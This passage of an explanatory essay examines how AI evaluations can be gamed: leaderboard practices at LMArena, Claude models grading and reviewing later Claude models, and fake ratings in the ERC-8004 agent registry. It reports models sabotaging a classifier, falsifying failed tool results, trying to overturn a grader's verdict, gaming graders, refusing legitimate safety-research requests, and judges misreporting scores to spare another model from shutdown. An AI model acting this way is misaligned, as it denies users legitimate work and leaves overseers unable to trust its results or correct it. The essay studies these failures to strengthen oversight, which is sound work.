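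Keeping models anonymous does little to stop a ranked company's employees from cheating. LMArena told developers when a test began and which codename their model had. A developer that runs its own model could also identify it by comparing the answers on the screen with the ones it had just sent.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The second column gives the position under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

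| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | No. The company gets the results privately and can withdraw a model during the test |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
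| List every retired model | Yes |

The first recommendation matters most, and it is close to what Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro proposed for credit ratings. Arena has not adopted it. Instead, if a company tested a model privately, Arena labels the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025 LMArena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but no longer specifies the number of votes. It corrects for lucky scores but doesn't address the larger advantage of having more versions to choose from.

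Arena also tightened the rules after the Maverick affair. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, so readers are less likely to misread small gaps like the one between Cohere's identical copies.

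### What the released data can confirm

Arena has published its scoring code and records changes to its method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Anyone with all the votes could recompute the ranking. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to release every vote behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, Arena promised only "a fraction of the data", and its current policy uses the same wording. Arena still says in both documents that anyone can audit the leaderboard from public data.

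Outsiders can do only a rough audit with a fraction of the votes. Suppose a model has 30,000 votes and Arena releases a random tenth of them. The full score has a standard error of about two points, but a score calculated from the 3,000 released votes has a standard error of more than six. An outsider would detect a score 30 points too high, but probably not one five points too high, which can be enough to change a model's rank. The audit is weaker if Arena does not choose the sample at random. Outsiders also can't tell from the data whether Arena discarded the right votes as suspicious, or whether real people cast the rest.

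Private tests are the hardest part to check. Arena's policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. The leaderboard doesn't show how many versions a company tried before the one it released. To count them, an outsider would probably have to visit the site thousands of times and ask the models to identify themselves, as Cohere's researchers did.

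## AI models that help to grade themselves

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public judge the answers. When an AI company tests a new model for dangerous behaviour, other AI models, often from the same company, do much of the judging. Sometimes the new model helps with its own testing.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used its model Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing the model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The disclosure is a short passage in the model's *System Card* (2026), the report on its abilities and safety that Anthropic published at release. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system built to measure it. It added that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

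Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own and believed that its usual training methods were unlikely to produce such goals.

### Do the reasons depend on the tests?

The second reason clearly depends on the tests, since Anthropic used them to look for dangerous goals. The passage doesn't say which tests Opus 4.6 had worked on or who reviewed its changes. A model that had successfully interfered with the tests would get the same clean result as a harmless one.

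Suppose 100 out of 10,000 models have dangerous goals, and sound tests would catch 80 of them. The other 20 would pass along with the 9,900 harmless models, so a model that passes would have about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models can interfere with the tests, and the tests catch only 20 of them, that chance rises to about 0.8%, only slightly below the 1% before testing. Nearly all the reassurance then has to come from believing that dangerous models are rare, which is Anthropic's first reason.

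That belief rests partly on experience with earlier models, and that experience is also incomplete. New tools that Anthropic used to assess Opus 4.6 found problems in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that those models' original assessments had missed. Anthropic judged that none of these problems posed a major new safety risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a more detailed argument for later models. It offers four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment depends directly on testing the model in question. But it is one of the two stronger reasons, since Anthropic says the second and third on their own make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

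Opus 4.6 would have had trouble influencing some of the evidence about it. Staff who used the model for ordinary work sent in hundreds of observations, and outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. To test whether its models would sabotage a measuring tool, Anthropic also asked them to write a classifier, a program that flags certain material, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier, but an older model, Opus 4.1, did so 0.8% of the time, in one case by "setting an impossibly high bar" so that the classifier would seem to work but find nothing useful.

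This is relevant evidence, though Anthropic calls the scenario somewhat leading and contrived. Opus 4.6 was also much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to try, so not catching it misbehaving is weaker evidence of good behavior than it would have been for Opus 4.1.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern hostile goals, but a careless model can also spoil a test. On difficult tasks, Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. During internal use, it once set an option whose name included a warning that anyone using it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. A model that behaves like this while repairing a test could change a score even without a hostile goal.

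A model can also refuse to help with evaluations. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to make evaluation prompts more realistic so that the model under test would not recognise them. Opus 4.6 declined, saying in part that this would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic considered whether this reason was a false excuse, but the model's internal activity suggested that it had mistaken the request for a harmful one. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of reasonable requests to help with safety research, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

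### Who graded Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, shows how much of the work AI models now do. Claude Mythos Preview, which appears several times in the table, was a more capable model that Anthropic had already built. Opus 4.7 was the version just before Opus 4.8.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Probe Opus 4.8 in simulated situations | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards |
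| Score those sessions | A separate judge model |
| Summarise records of its training | Opus 4.7 |
| Score how well it follows Anthropic's written principles for Claude | Opus 4.7 |
| Look for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities | Mythos Preview |
| Review the written alignment assessment | Mythos Preview |

None of these jobs went to Opus 4.8 itself. People wrote most of the scenarios, read samples of the transcripts and drew the conclusions.

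The simulated situations were the broadest test. Each of the two investigator models explored all of Anthropic's roughly 1,300 scenarios, making about 2,600 sessions. An investigator could play the user, invent the results of the tools that Opus 4.8 tried to use, and rewind a conversation to try something else. One session could contain dozens of conversations. The judge then scored several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud.

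Anthropic describes the judge as separate, but its chart captions attribute the scoring to the two investigator models. The judge may therefore have been just a fresh copy of an investigator. Changing the investigator never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. But both investigators were Claude models, so their agreement can't rule out a shared blind spot.

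Software based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for signs of surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. They found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from what the task asked for. In some cases it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

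Something similar happened during internal use, though very rarely. In one session, an AI grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was mistaken and tried to change its verdict rather than revise the work.

### A review by another Claude

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal discussions and direct other AI agents to help. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and said it wanted to publish the model's opinion.

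Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and candid, and found no false statements or bad-faith omissions. It had three criticisms:

- Anthropic concluded that speculation about graders had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but no test looked specifically for a model that games its training.
- Staff had discussed a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft did not clearly connect the reports of this with evidence from inside the model that it knew it was taking a shortcut.
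- Anthropic needed to confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training reflected a check of the version it was releasing.

Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

The criticisms are useful because a reader can consider them without trusting Mythos Preview. Its overall endorsement is worth less because Anthropic made the model, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read. The review also wasn't independent of earlier ones by default. When Anthropic didn't tell the model to avoid earlier reviews, it found its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one.

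In February, Opus 4.5 reviewed Opus 4.6 and warned that the newer model's safeguards seemed weaker when it operated a computer than in conversation. Anthropic thought the assessment was largely fair, but said Claude didn't yet have the research or analysis skills to be trusted as an independent authority.

### The most capable model has no stronger examiner

Anthropic used to avoid self-grading in its simulated tests by always using a version of its previous best model as the investigator. When it tested Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself as investigators, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that testing. The scores followed the same trends with either investigator, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

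The change has a reasonable motive, since an older model may not be capable enough to detect problems in the new one. But an older model also has less in common with the new one, whereas a model of equal ability may be the new model itself. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.8 card that it hopes to make its investigators more capable as the models they test improve.

Later cards give some reason to doubt that Claude-based testing always favours the newest Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a review by Claude, a discussion of possible blind spots in the automated tests, and a section on self-recognition bias. It describes the model as one of the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which is weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

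The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives their release date as 9 November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the system card has a section on self-serving bias. Anthropic also used AI models to examine how far the tests could be trusted. An investigator model with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test.

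The judge scored 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts at least 6 out of 10, which means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice or action. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the card gives little idea of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection matters because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about ordinary use if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

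AI-written tests may be part of the reason AI models can tell when they are being tested. Opus 4.8 could easily tell Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones, which Anthropic attributed to subtle clues in style and narrative that are hard to keep out of AI-written text. Test sessions that started from real work and used a real computer system were harder to recognize as tests.

### Judges that share assumptions

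A second Claude judge may add little to the first because models from one family are likely to make the same mistakes. Opus 4.6 learned partly from AI models' feedback, and Opus 4.8 learned partly from text written by other models. Anthropic also trains its models to follow its written principles, so the judge and the model it grades may learn the same misunderstanding of them.

In the test of those principles, Opus 4.7 scored about 1,000 conversations on 15 measures, and Opus 4.8 came first or tied for first on all of them. Anthropic warned that the scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model might score well just because it reasons the way its grader does. Anthropic did not think this explained much of the result, citing its tests for self-preference. Those tests only changed the name on a transcript, so they can't show whether Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to reasoning like its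 own.

Suppose three judges each make errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the three scores has a typical error 58% as large as a single judge's. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.75, the typical error is 91% as large, so adding the second and third judges barely helps. Scoring more sessions does not remove an error that all three judges share.

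### Measuring self-preference

A judge model has a self-preference if it scores its own output higher than the quality warrants. The simplest measure is the gap between the scores it gives its own answers and those it gives another model's. The gap alone is not proof of self-preference, because the judge's answers may be better.

A better measure subtracts a reference judgment, such as the average score from a panel of human experts. If *J* is the judge's average score for its own answers and *R* is the reference score for the same answers, then

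bias = *J* − *R*.

This calculation still doesn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from general generosity, so it helps to repeat it for a rival's answers and subtract the result.

| | Judge's score | Reference score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 8.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Rival's answers | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

The judge scores its own answers 1.2 points higher than the rival's, but according to the reference they are only 0.8 points better. The judge overrates its own answers by 0.6 points and the rival's by 0.2, so its self-preference is 0.4 points.

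The calculation is accurate only if the human experts' scores are. If the experts also overrated the judge's answers by 0.3, perhaps because they like long, confident replies, the true self-preference would be 0.7.

Questions with a known answer help to show whether a judge that prefers its own answers is biased or correct. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right. The judge was right on 70 and the rival on 30. If the judge chooses its own answer 80 times, as many as 70 of those choices could be correct, even though the total looks like bias. Suppose it chooses its own answer in 68 of the 70 cases where it was right and in 12 of the 30 where it was wrong. It has then made 12 mistakes in its own favour and two against.

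Even those 12 mistakes may not be favouritism. A model that got a sum wrong may repeat the error when it checks, and so accept its own answer. A sibling model with the same gap in its knowledge would accept it too. Such shared errors harm people who rely on the score as much as favouritism would.

### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic removes differences in quality in another way. It gives a judge the same transcripts and changes only the label, which names either Claude or another company's model as their source. In some transcripts, the model does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. The judge scores how safe the behaviour was from 0 to 10, and any difference in scores between the two versions must come from the label.

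Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two smaller Claude models, gave measurably more favourable scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded that they were Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points.

In May, Anthropic tested the judges under four conditions: with or without the reminder, and with or without time to reason before scoring. Opus 4.7 had a small but statistically significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one condition. Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias in any of them. That is good news for future tests, but Opus 4.7 had done much of the assessment of Opus 4.8.

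If a judge favours all Claude models equally, by 0.4 points, the bias cancels out when Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, the main comparison in its simulated tests. It doesn't cancel out in comparisons with other companies' models. It also makes every Claude model look a little safer than it is, which could affect a decision about whether one is safe enough to release.

In both rounds of testing, the model that wrote the transcripts was not one of the judges. The results therefore show how a judge responds to Claude's name, but not whether it recognises and favours its own writing when it isn't told who wrote it.

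### When a low score has consequences

In 2026, researchers found that some AI models misreported another model's score when a low score meant the other model would be shut down. A replication found similar leniency towards human employees, so the first result may reflect a general reluctance to cause harm more than loyalty among AI models.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who uses the scores, because a verdict softened out of kindness is still wrong. Anthropic's label tests don't address this, because they varied who had supposedly written a transcript but not what would happen to the writer. The same design could test the effect of consequences by giving the judge identical transcripts with different descriptions of what a low score would lead to. Operators can also avoid telling the judge what the score is for, although a capable model may guess.

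### Outside judges, hidden names and human checks

Using judges from several companies is the most obvious remedy. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute did this with Petri, a public set of simulated tests similar to Anthropic's but with about a quarter as many scenarios. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as investigators, and both also judged the results, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final score was the average of the three judges' scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all six measures.

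Averaging the three judges' scores reduces favouritism but doesn't always remove it. If the Claude judge scores Claude models 0.4 points too high and the other two judges are neutral, the average is still 0.13 points too high. If each judge scores its own company's models 0.4 points too high, all three companies gain 0.13 points and the comparison between them is fair, but a fourth company with no judge on the panel is at a disadvantage.

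The outside judges may not be neutral, either. In one comparison, judges from other companies favoured Claude models about as much as a Claude judge did. The Claude models may have deserved the higher scores, or all the judges may have had similar tastes, in which case the outside judges could not correct the bias. Deciding between these explanations requires a reference from outside the group of judges, because the judges would agree either way.

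Hiding the author's name is easy and directly addresses the effect Anthropic measured in Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. It does less about style, since a judge may favour writing that resembles its own without knowing who wrote it. Another model could paraphrase the answers first, but in a safety test the exact words may be the evidence.

Reference answers work well when a task has a definite result. In one test, Anthropic gave models small, deliberately misleading programs and asked what value a setting would have. The code determined the right answer, so the judge's preferences hardly mattered. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in web pages, and an ordinary program checked whether each attack had succeeded. But no program can check whether an answer was manipulative or a refusal was reasonable.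 Reference answers also fail if the model being tested can edit them or the program that applies them, and Opus 4.6 had debugged similar software.

The remaining check is human review. Experts spent over a hundred hours on the alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Spending just five minutes on each of the 2,600 simulated sessions would take about 217 hours, so people can read only some of them, and the judge model often selects which ones. For example, Mythos Preview scored 780 transcripts for signs that Opus 4.8 was deliberately underperforming, and a researcher reviewed the five that scored above a set threshold. None of the five showed clear signs of deliberate underperformance.

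Those five could reveal false alarms, but not cases that Mythos Preview had missed among the other 775. To find missed cases, a person would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it had passed, without seeing its scores. The rarer the missed cases are, the more transcripts the person would need to read. The engineering colleges in Gujarat likewise remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, whether or not a reading looked suspicious.

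## A public registry where AI agents rate one another

When Anthropic assesses a new Claude model, it picks the judges, keeps the transcripts and publishes the scores. ERC-8004, a technical standard for AI agents, is an attempt to rate AI systems without giving one organization that control. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as fetching data or making trades, and they may hire and pay one another. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. The ratings are stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy and check, so nobody can quietly delete a bad rating. If the problems with ratings came mainly from whoever runs them, ERC-8004's ratings should be unusually good.

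De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. The design has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each one contains a number, up to two free-text labels, the account that sent it and, optionally, a link to evidence.
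- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by repeating a computation or through hardware attestation.

By mid-May, nobody had confirmed a live validation registry. In July a volunteer put an unofficial version on another blockchain, Base, after asking in the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004* whether anyone was already planning one. In practice, people have had to rely mostly on the ratings.

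### The rule against rating yourself

The reputation registry compares account addresses and rejects a rating if it comes from the agent's registered owner or an operator the owner has approved. But anyone can create a new account in seconds without giving a name, so an owner can praise their own agent from another account. In a tutorial, the blockchain company Quicknode tells developers who run into the self-rating error to "Connect a different wallet." The advice is presumably for people testing their software, but owners can use the same method to inflate their agents' ratings.

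A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The live registry doesn't require this. The rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but it would also have let an agent turn away customers who seemed likely to complain. An owner could still have given permission to their own second account, and the draft acknowledged that people could inflate the reputation of fake agents.

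### Who can change the record

The registry has no operator that can delete a rating, as Amazon can delete a review, or move one to a separate page, as Yelp can. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that no reader of the blockchain's ratings, including Quicknode's own website, can forge or remove one. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but both the rating and the withdrawal stay visible.

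A registry's owner still has some control, though. In *ERC-8004 in production*, a discussion among Ethereum developers, one participant objects that each blockchain's registry has a single owner, and another objects that its program can be upgraded. An owner who replaced the program could change who may submit ratings or how the registry averages them. The old entries would remain in the ledger's history and the replacement would be public, so users would probably notice the change, but they couldn't veto it.

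### What the ratings contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch until 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. They also downloaded the files that the entries linked to and recorded the transaction fees for each rating.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
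|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
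| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Many of the agents were little more than registry entries. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared on 49,187 of them. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with ratings had no link to a registration file, so it is hard to see how a reviewer would have known what they did.

The researchers checked whether each rating's linked file named a payment or a task, as evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. A reviewer could have used an agent without leaving this evidence, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment in the format used by x402, a popular method for paying agents in digital dollars. Only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but a great many of them would need to have done so for the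 ratings to reflect real use.

Claiming a payment didn't make a rating more believable either. On Base, 770 ratings came with a supposed proof of payment, and 92.6% of those came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The registry doesn't check the proof, so a reviewer can type in anything, whereas Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label requires a purchase.

The ratings also measure different things. On Base, 730 of them recorded revenue, mostly in the hundreds or thousands. If an agent has two quality ratings of 80 and a revenue report of 1,700, its average is 620. Sorting by label solves only part of the problem, because some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.

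Agents registered under ERC-8004 rarely rate one another, despite the standard's purpose. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, examined Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that about 95% of the 34,019 agents there had no reviewer, and that most ratings came from ordinary accounts rather than registered agents. An ordinary account may belong to a person or a program, so this doesn't show that people wrote the ratings.

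### How the researchers identified coordinated reviewers

A new account can't submit a rating until somebody sends it a little currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues found the first account to fund each reviewer, then the first account to fund that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, on the theory that one person had set them all up.

Flagging reviewers who share a first funder could catch innocent people. Two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts may have the same first funder, because exchanges often pay many customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A company might also pay its customers' first fees. The flagged shares are better read as the proportion of reviewers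 with a common source of money than as the proportion proven to have cheated.

A careful cheat could also evade the method by funding each account from a different exchange. And because the funding rule excludes smart contracts, it would on its own miss one of the clearest cases in the data, in which a single operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them had no further activity.

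The flagged accounts' behavior is stronger evidence of coordination than their funding is. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded by one source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They submitted 6,295 of those ratings in a single day, which unrelated reviewers would be very unlikely to do.

Coordinated ratings don't always raise an agent's average, however. Nearly three quarters of those 21,863 ratings gave the same score, 70. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the typical agent's average by 9.1 points. On Ethereum they raised it by 11 points, and by 15.9 for agents that had a valid file and listed a service, which are the ones a customer would be most likely to hire. The Ethereum pattern looks like promotion. The BNB Smart Chain pattern may come from an automated testing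 service, or from someone filling the registry with activity for their own reasons.

### The price of a better average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to raise the average to *T* by adding ratings at the maximum, *V*. Each new rating is *V* − *T* above the target, and together they have to make up for the *n* old ratings, which are on average *T* − *m* below it. The number needed is therefore

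*k* = *n*(*T* − *m*) / (*V* − *T*), rounded up.

If ten ratings average 80 out of 100, raising the average to 90 takes ten more ratings of 100, because (800 + 1,000) / 20 = 90.

| Target average | Extra ratings of 100 needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 4 | 1 cent | 22 cents |
| 90 | 10 | 3 cents | 55 cents |
| 95 | 30 | 8 cents | $1.65 |
| 99 | 190 | 51 cents | $10.45 |

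Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90.

The table assumes that whoever computes the average ignores scores above 100. But the registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, so a single rating of 190 would also lift the average of the ten old ratings to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Using the median instead would prevent both manipulations, but it wouldn't prevent someone from adding eleven ratings of 100, which would outnumber the ten honest ones and still cost only three cents on Base.

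Little money has been at stake so far. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. That is still about 259 times the fee for one rating, so manipulation could be profitable. The researchers did not look at whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

### Scoring was always meant to happen elsewhere

The designers could fairly object that Xiong and colleagues mostly tested something nobody recommended. They had already written in the first draft that scoring "will likely occur off-chain" (outside the blockchain), through specialised services. In a later draft of the Ethereum standard, they warned that fake accounts could manipulate an average over all reviewers, and said that the standard's contribution was to make ratings public in a common format. They expected other people to build systems that judged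 the reviewers.

This is a reasonable division of labour. With certificate logs, too, outsiders work out which entries are suspicious. But a website's owner knows which certificates it asked for, whereas no outsider knows which of an agent's 200 reviewers were real customers. An outside scorer also can't replace the bad ratings it discards with good ones. On Base, discarding the flagged ratings leaves 87% of rated agents with none.

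Registration has kept growing anyway. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agents registered in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026, over three times the total that Xiong and colleagues counted on three blockchains in May. The two counts may not cover the same blockchains, and neither shows how many agents were doing any work.

### Why cleverer averaging doesn't help

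A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all accounts alike. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that fake accounts can defeat any symmetric rule unless it gives everyone the same score.

To see how the proof works, suppose 100 agents have rated one another and one of them, Ada, has the highest score. An attacker creates 100 new accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern, so that each new account corresponds to a real agent. However sophisticated a symmetric rule is, its calculations give the same results for both groups, so the fake Ada gets the same score as the real one.

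At the median fee, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of setting up the accounts. The copy would not initially pass a rule that also considered account age, but an attacker can create accounts now and use them next year.

A scoring rule can fall outside the proof if it starts from particular accounts the reader already trusts. Even if the fake group is a perfect copy, the reader has no connection to it.

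### Limits on trust

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a set of rules for approving payments to agents. It treats trust as a limited amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of these trust relationships, and only up to the amount they allow.

If the only links from honest agents to a fraudster's accounts are two that carry $10 each, honest buyers together can never have more than $20 at risk at once. The fraudster can create thousands more accounts and have them trust one another with $1,000 each, but a payment from any honest buyer still has to cross one of the two $10 links.

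When a buyer pays, AgentValve reserves that amount on every link along the route. It releases the amount if the buyer is satisfied or neutral, and permanently removes it if the buyer complains. A fraudster who cheats someone out of $15 in this example can put only $5 more at risk, no matter how many new names they use.

A malicious buyer could abuse complaints by paying honest agents and then complaining to use up the trust between them. AgentValve limits this damage by letting attackers gain links into the honest group only when they pay honest sellers who satisfy them, and by capping the number of links a payment can pass through. If the cap is four links, each dollar that attackers have paid to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust among honest agents.

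Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network they built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed within the limit, but the mathematics guarantees this, so the test mostly shows that the software works. It can't show whether real agents would set sensible limits. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, which is a lot if the purchase is only a few cents.

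The limits also don't measure the quality of anyone's work, and they differ from buyer to buyer, so AgentValve can't produce a public ranking. A competent newcomer whom nobody trusts yet is in the same position as a fake. To address this, AgentValve starts with a set of accounts assumed to be honest and lets a new seller pay one of them for a first link. Whoever chooses those accounts has much of an operator's influence.

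### Deposits that a cheat would lose

Staking is another way to make fake accounts expensive. An agent or reviewer puts down a deposit and loses it if they turn out to be dishonest.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when a deposit is necessary. In the model, an agent with a good reputation can keep working honestly, or it can cheat once, abandon its name and start again. Suppose cheating would bring in $200, and the agent would lose $50 of future profit while building up a new name to the value of the old one. Reputation alone won't keep it honest, but a deposit of more than $150 will. However, honest agents have to lock up the same deposit, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this raises the cost of honest work.

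A deposit also requires somebody to decide when an agent has cheated, which is easiest if the work was a computation. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, the builders of a system called AgentChain describe how they settle disputes over a result. The two sides search for the first step where their calculations differ. Each round of the search cuts the disputed stretch to an eighth, so 11 rounds reduce a calculation of four billion steps to one step, which a program on the blockchain can check. The side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

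This method can't settle arguments about whether a market report was any good. Another participant in the thread describes AgentBond, where three reviewers look at the request and the work, and the majority decides who gets the deposit. This brings back the original problem, because the reviewers may be careless or have a stake in the outcome.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

A dispute in March 2025 shows how a vote of this kind can go wrong even when the voters have money at risk. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. When a result is disputed, people who hold a digital token called UMA vote on it, and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have staked. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't lose a small part of their stake.

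The token holders decided the answer was yes, although the two governments had not signed anything. The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month too late. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but gave no refunds.

Press reports at the time said that one holder had cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, from three accounts. Splitting the tokens across accounts gave the holder no extra voting power, so counting tokens instead of accounts solves the problem of fake identities. But it gives wealthy holders more say. Someone with a quarter of the vote needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win.

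It is much less clear whether this holder had bet on the result. Critics alleged that the holder had manipulated the vote for profit. Others blamed carelessness by large holders who vote in every dispute and don't bet on Polymarket. The blockchain shows how many tokens each account voted with, but not who owns the account or what else they own, and voters didn't have to declare their bets.

The penalty would not have deterred a voter with a large bet. Suppose a holder has staked $1 million in tokens, voting with the minority costs 0.1% of that, and the holder has bet $50,000 on "yes". Even if the holder expected to be in the minority, voting "yes" would risk only $1,000 for a chance to win the bet.

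Like the bonus that Merrifield and Saari proposed for astronomers, the reward pays people for agreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A holder who thought the answer was no but expected "yes" to win would have earned more by voting yes.

### Companies that score agents

Several companies now turn the registry's ratings into scores of their own. Quicknode ignores ratings outside 0 to 100, counts only certain labels, and gives less weight to reviewers whose accounts have little history. Helixa, which Xiong and colleagues mention, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. Although the registry has no operator, the company that runs each score decides which reviewers to believe.

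Quicknode lowers an agent's reliability score if reviewers often withdraw their ratings of it, because it treats withdrawals as a sign of trouble. But the agent has no control over those withdrawals. Someone who wanted to hurt a competitor could in principle rate it from several accounts and then withdraw every rating.

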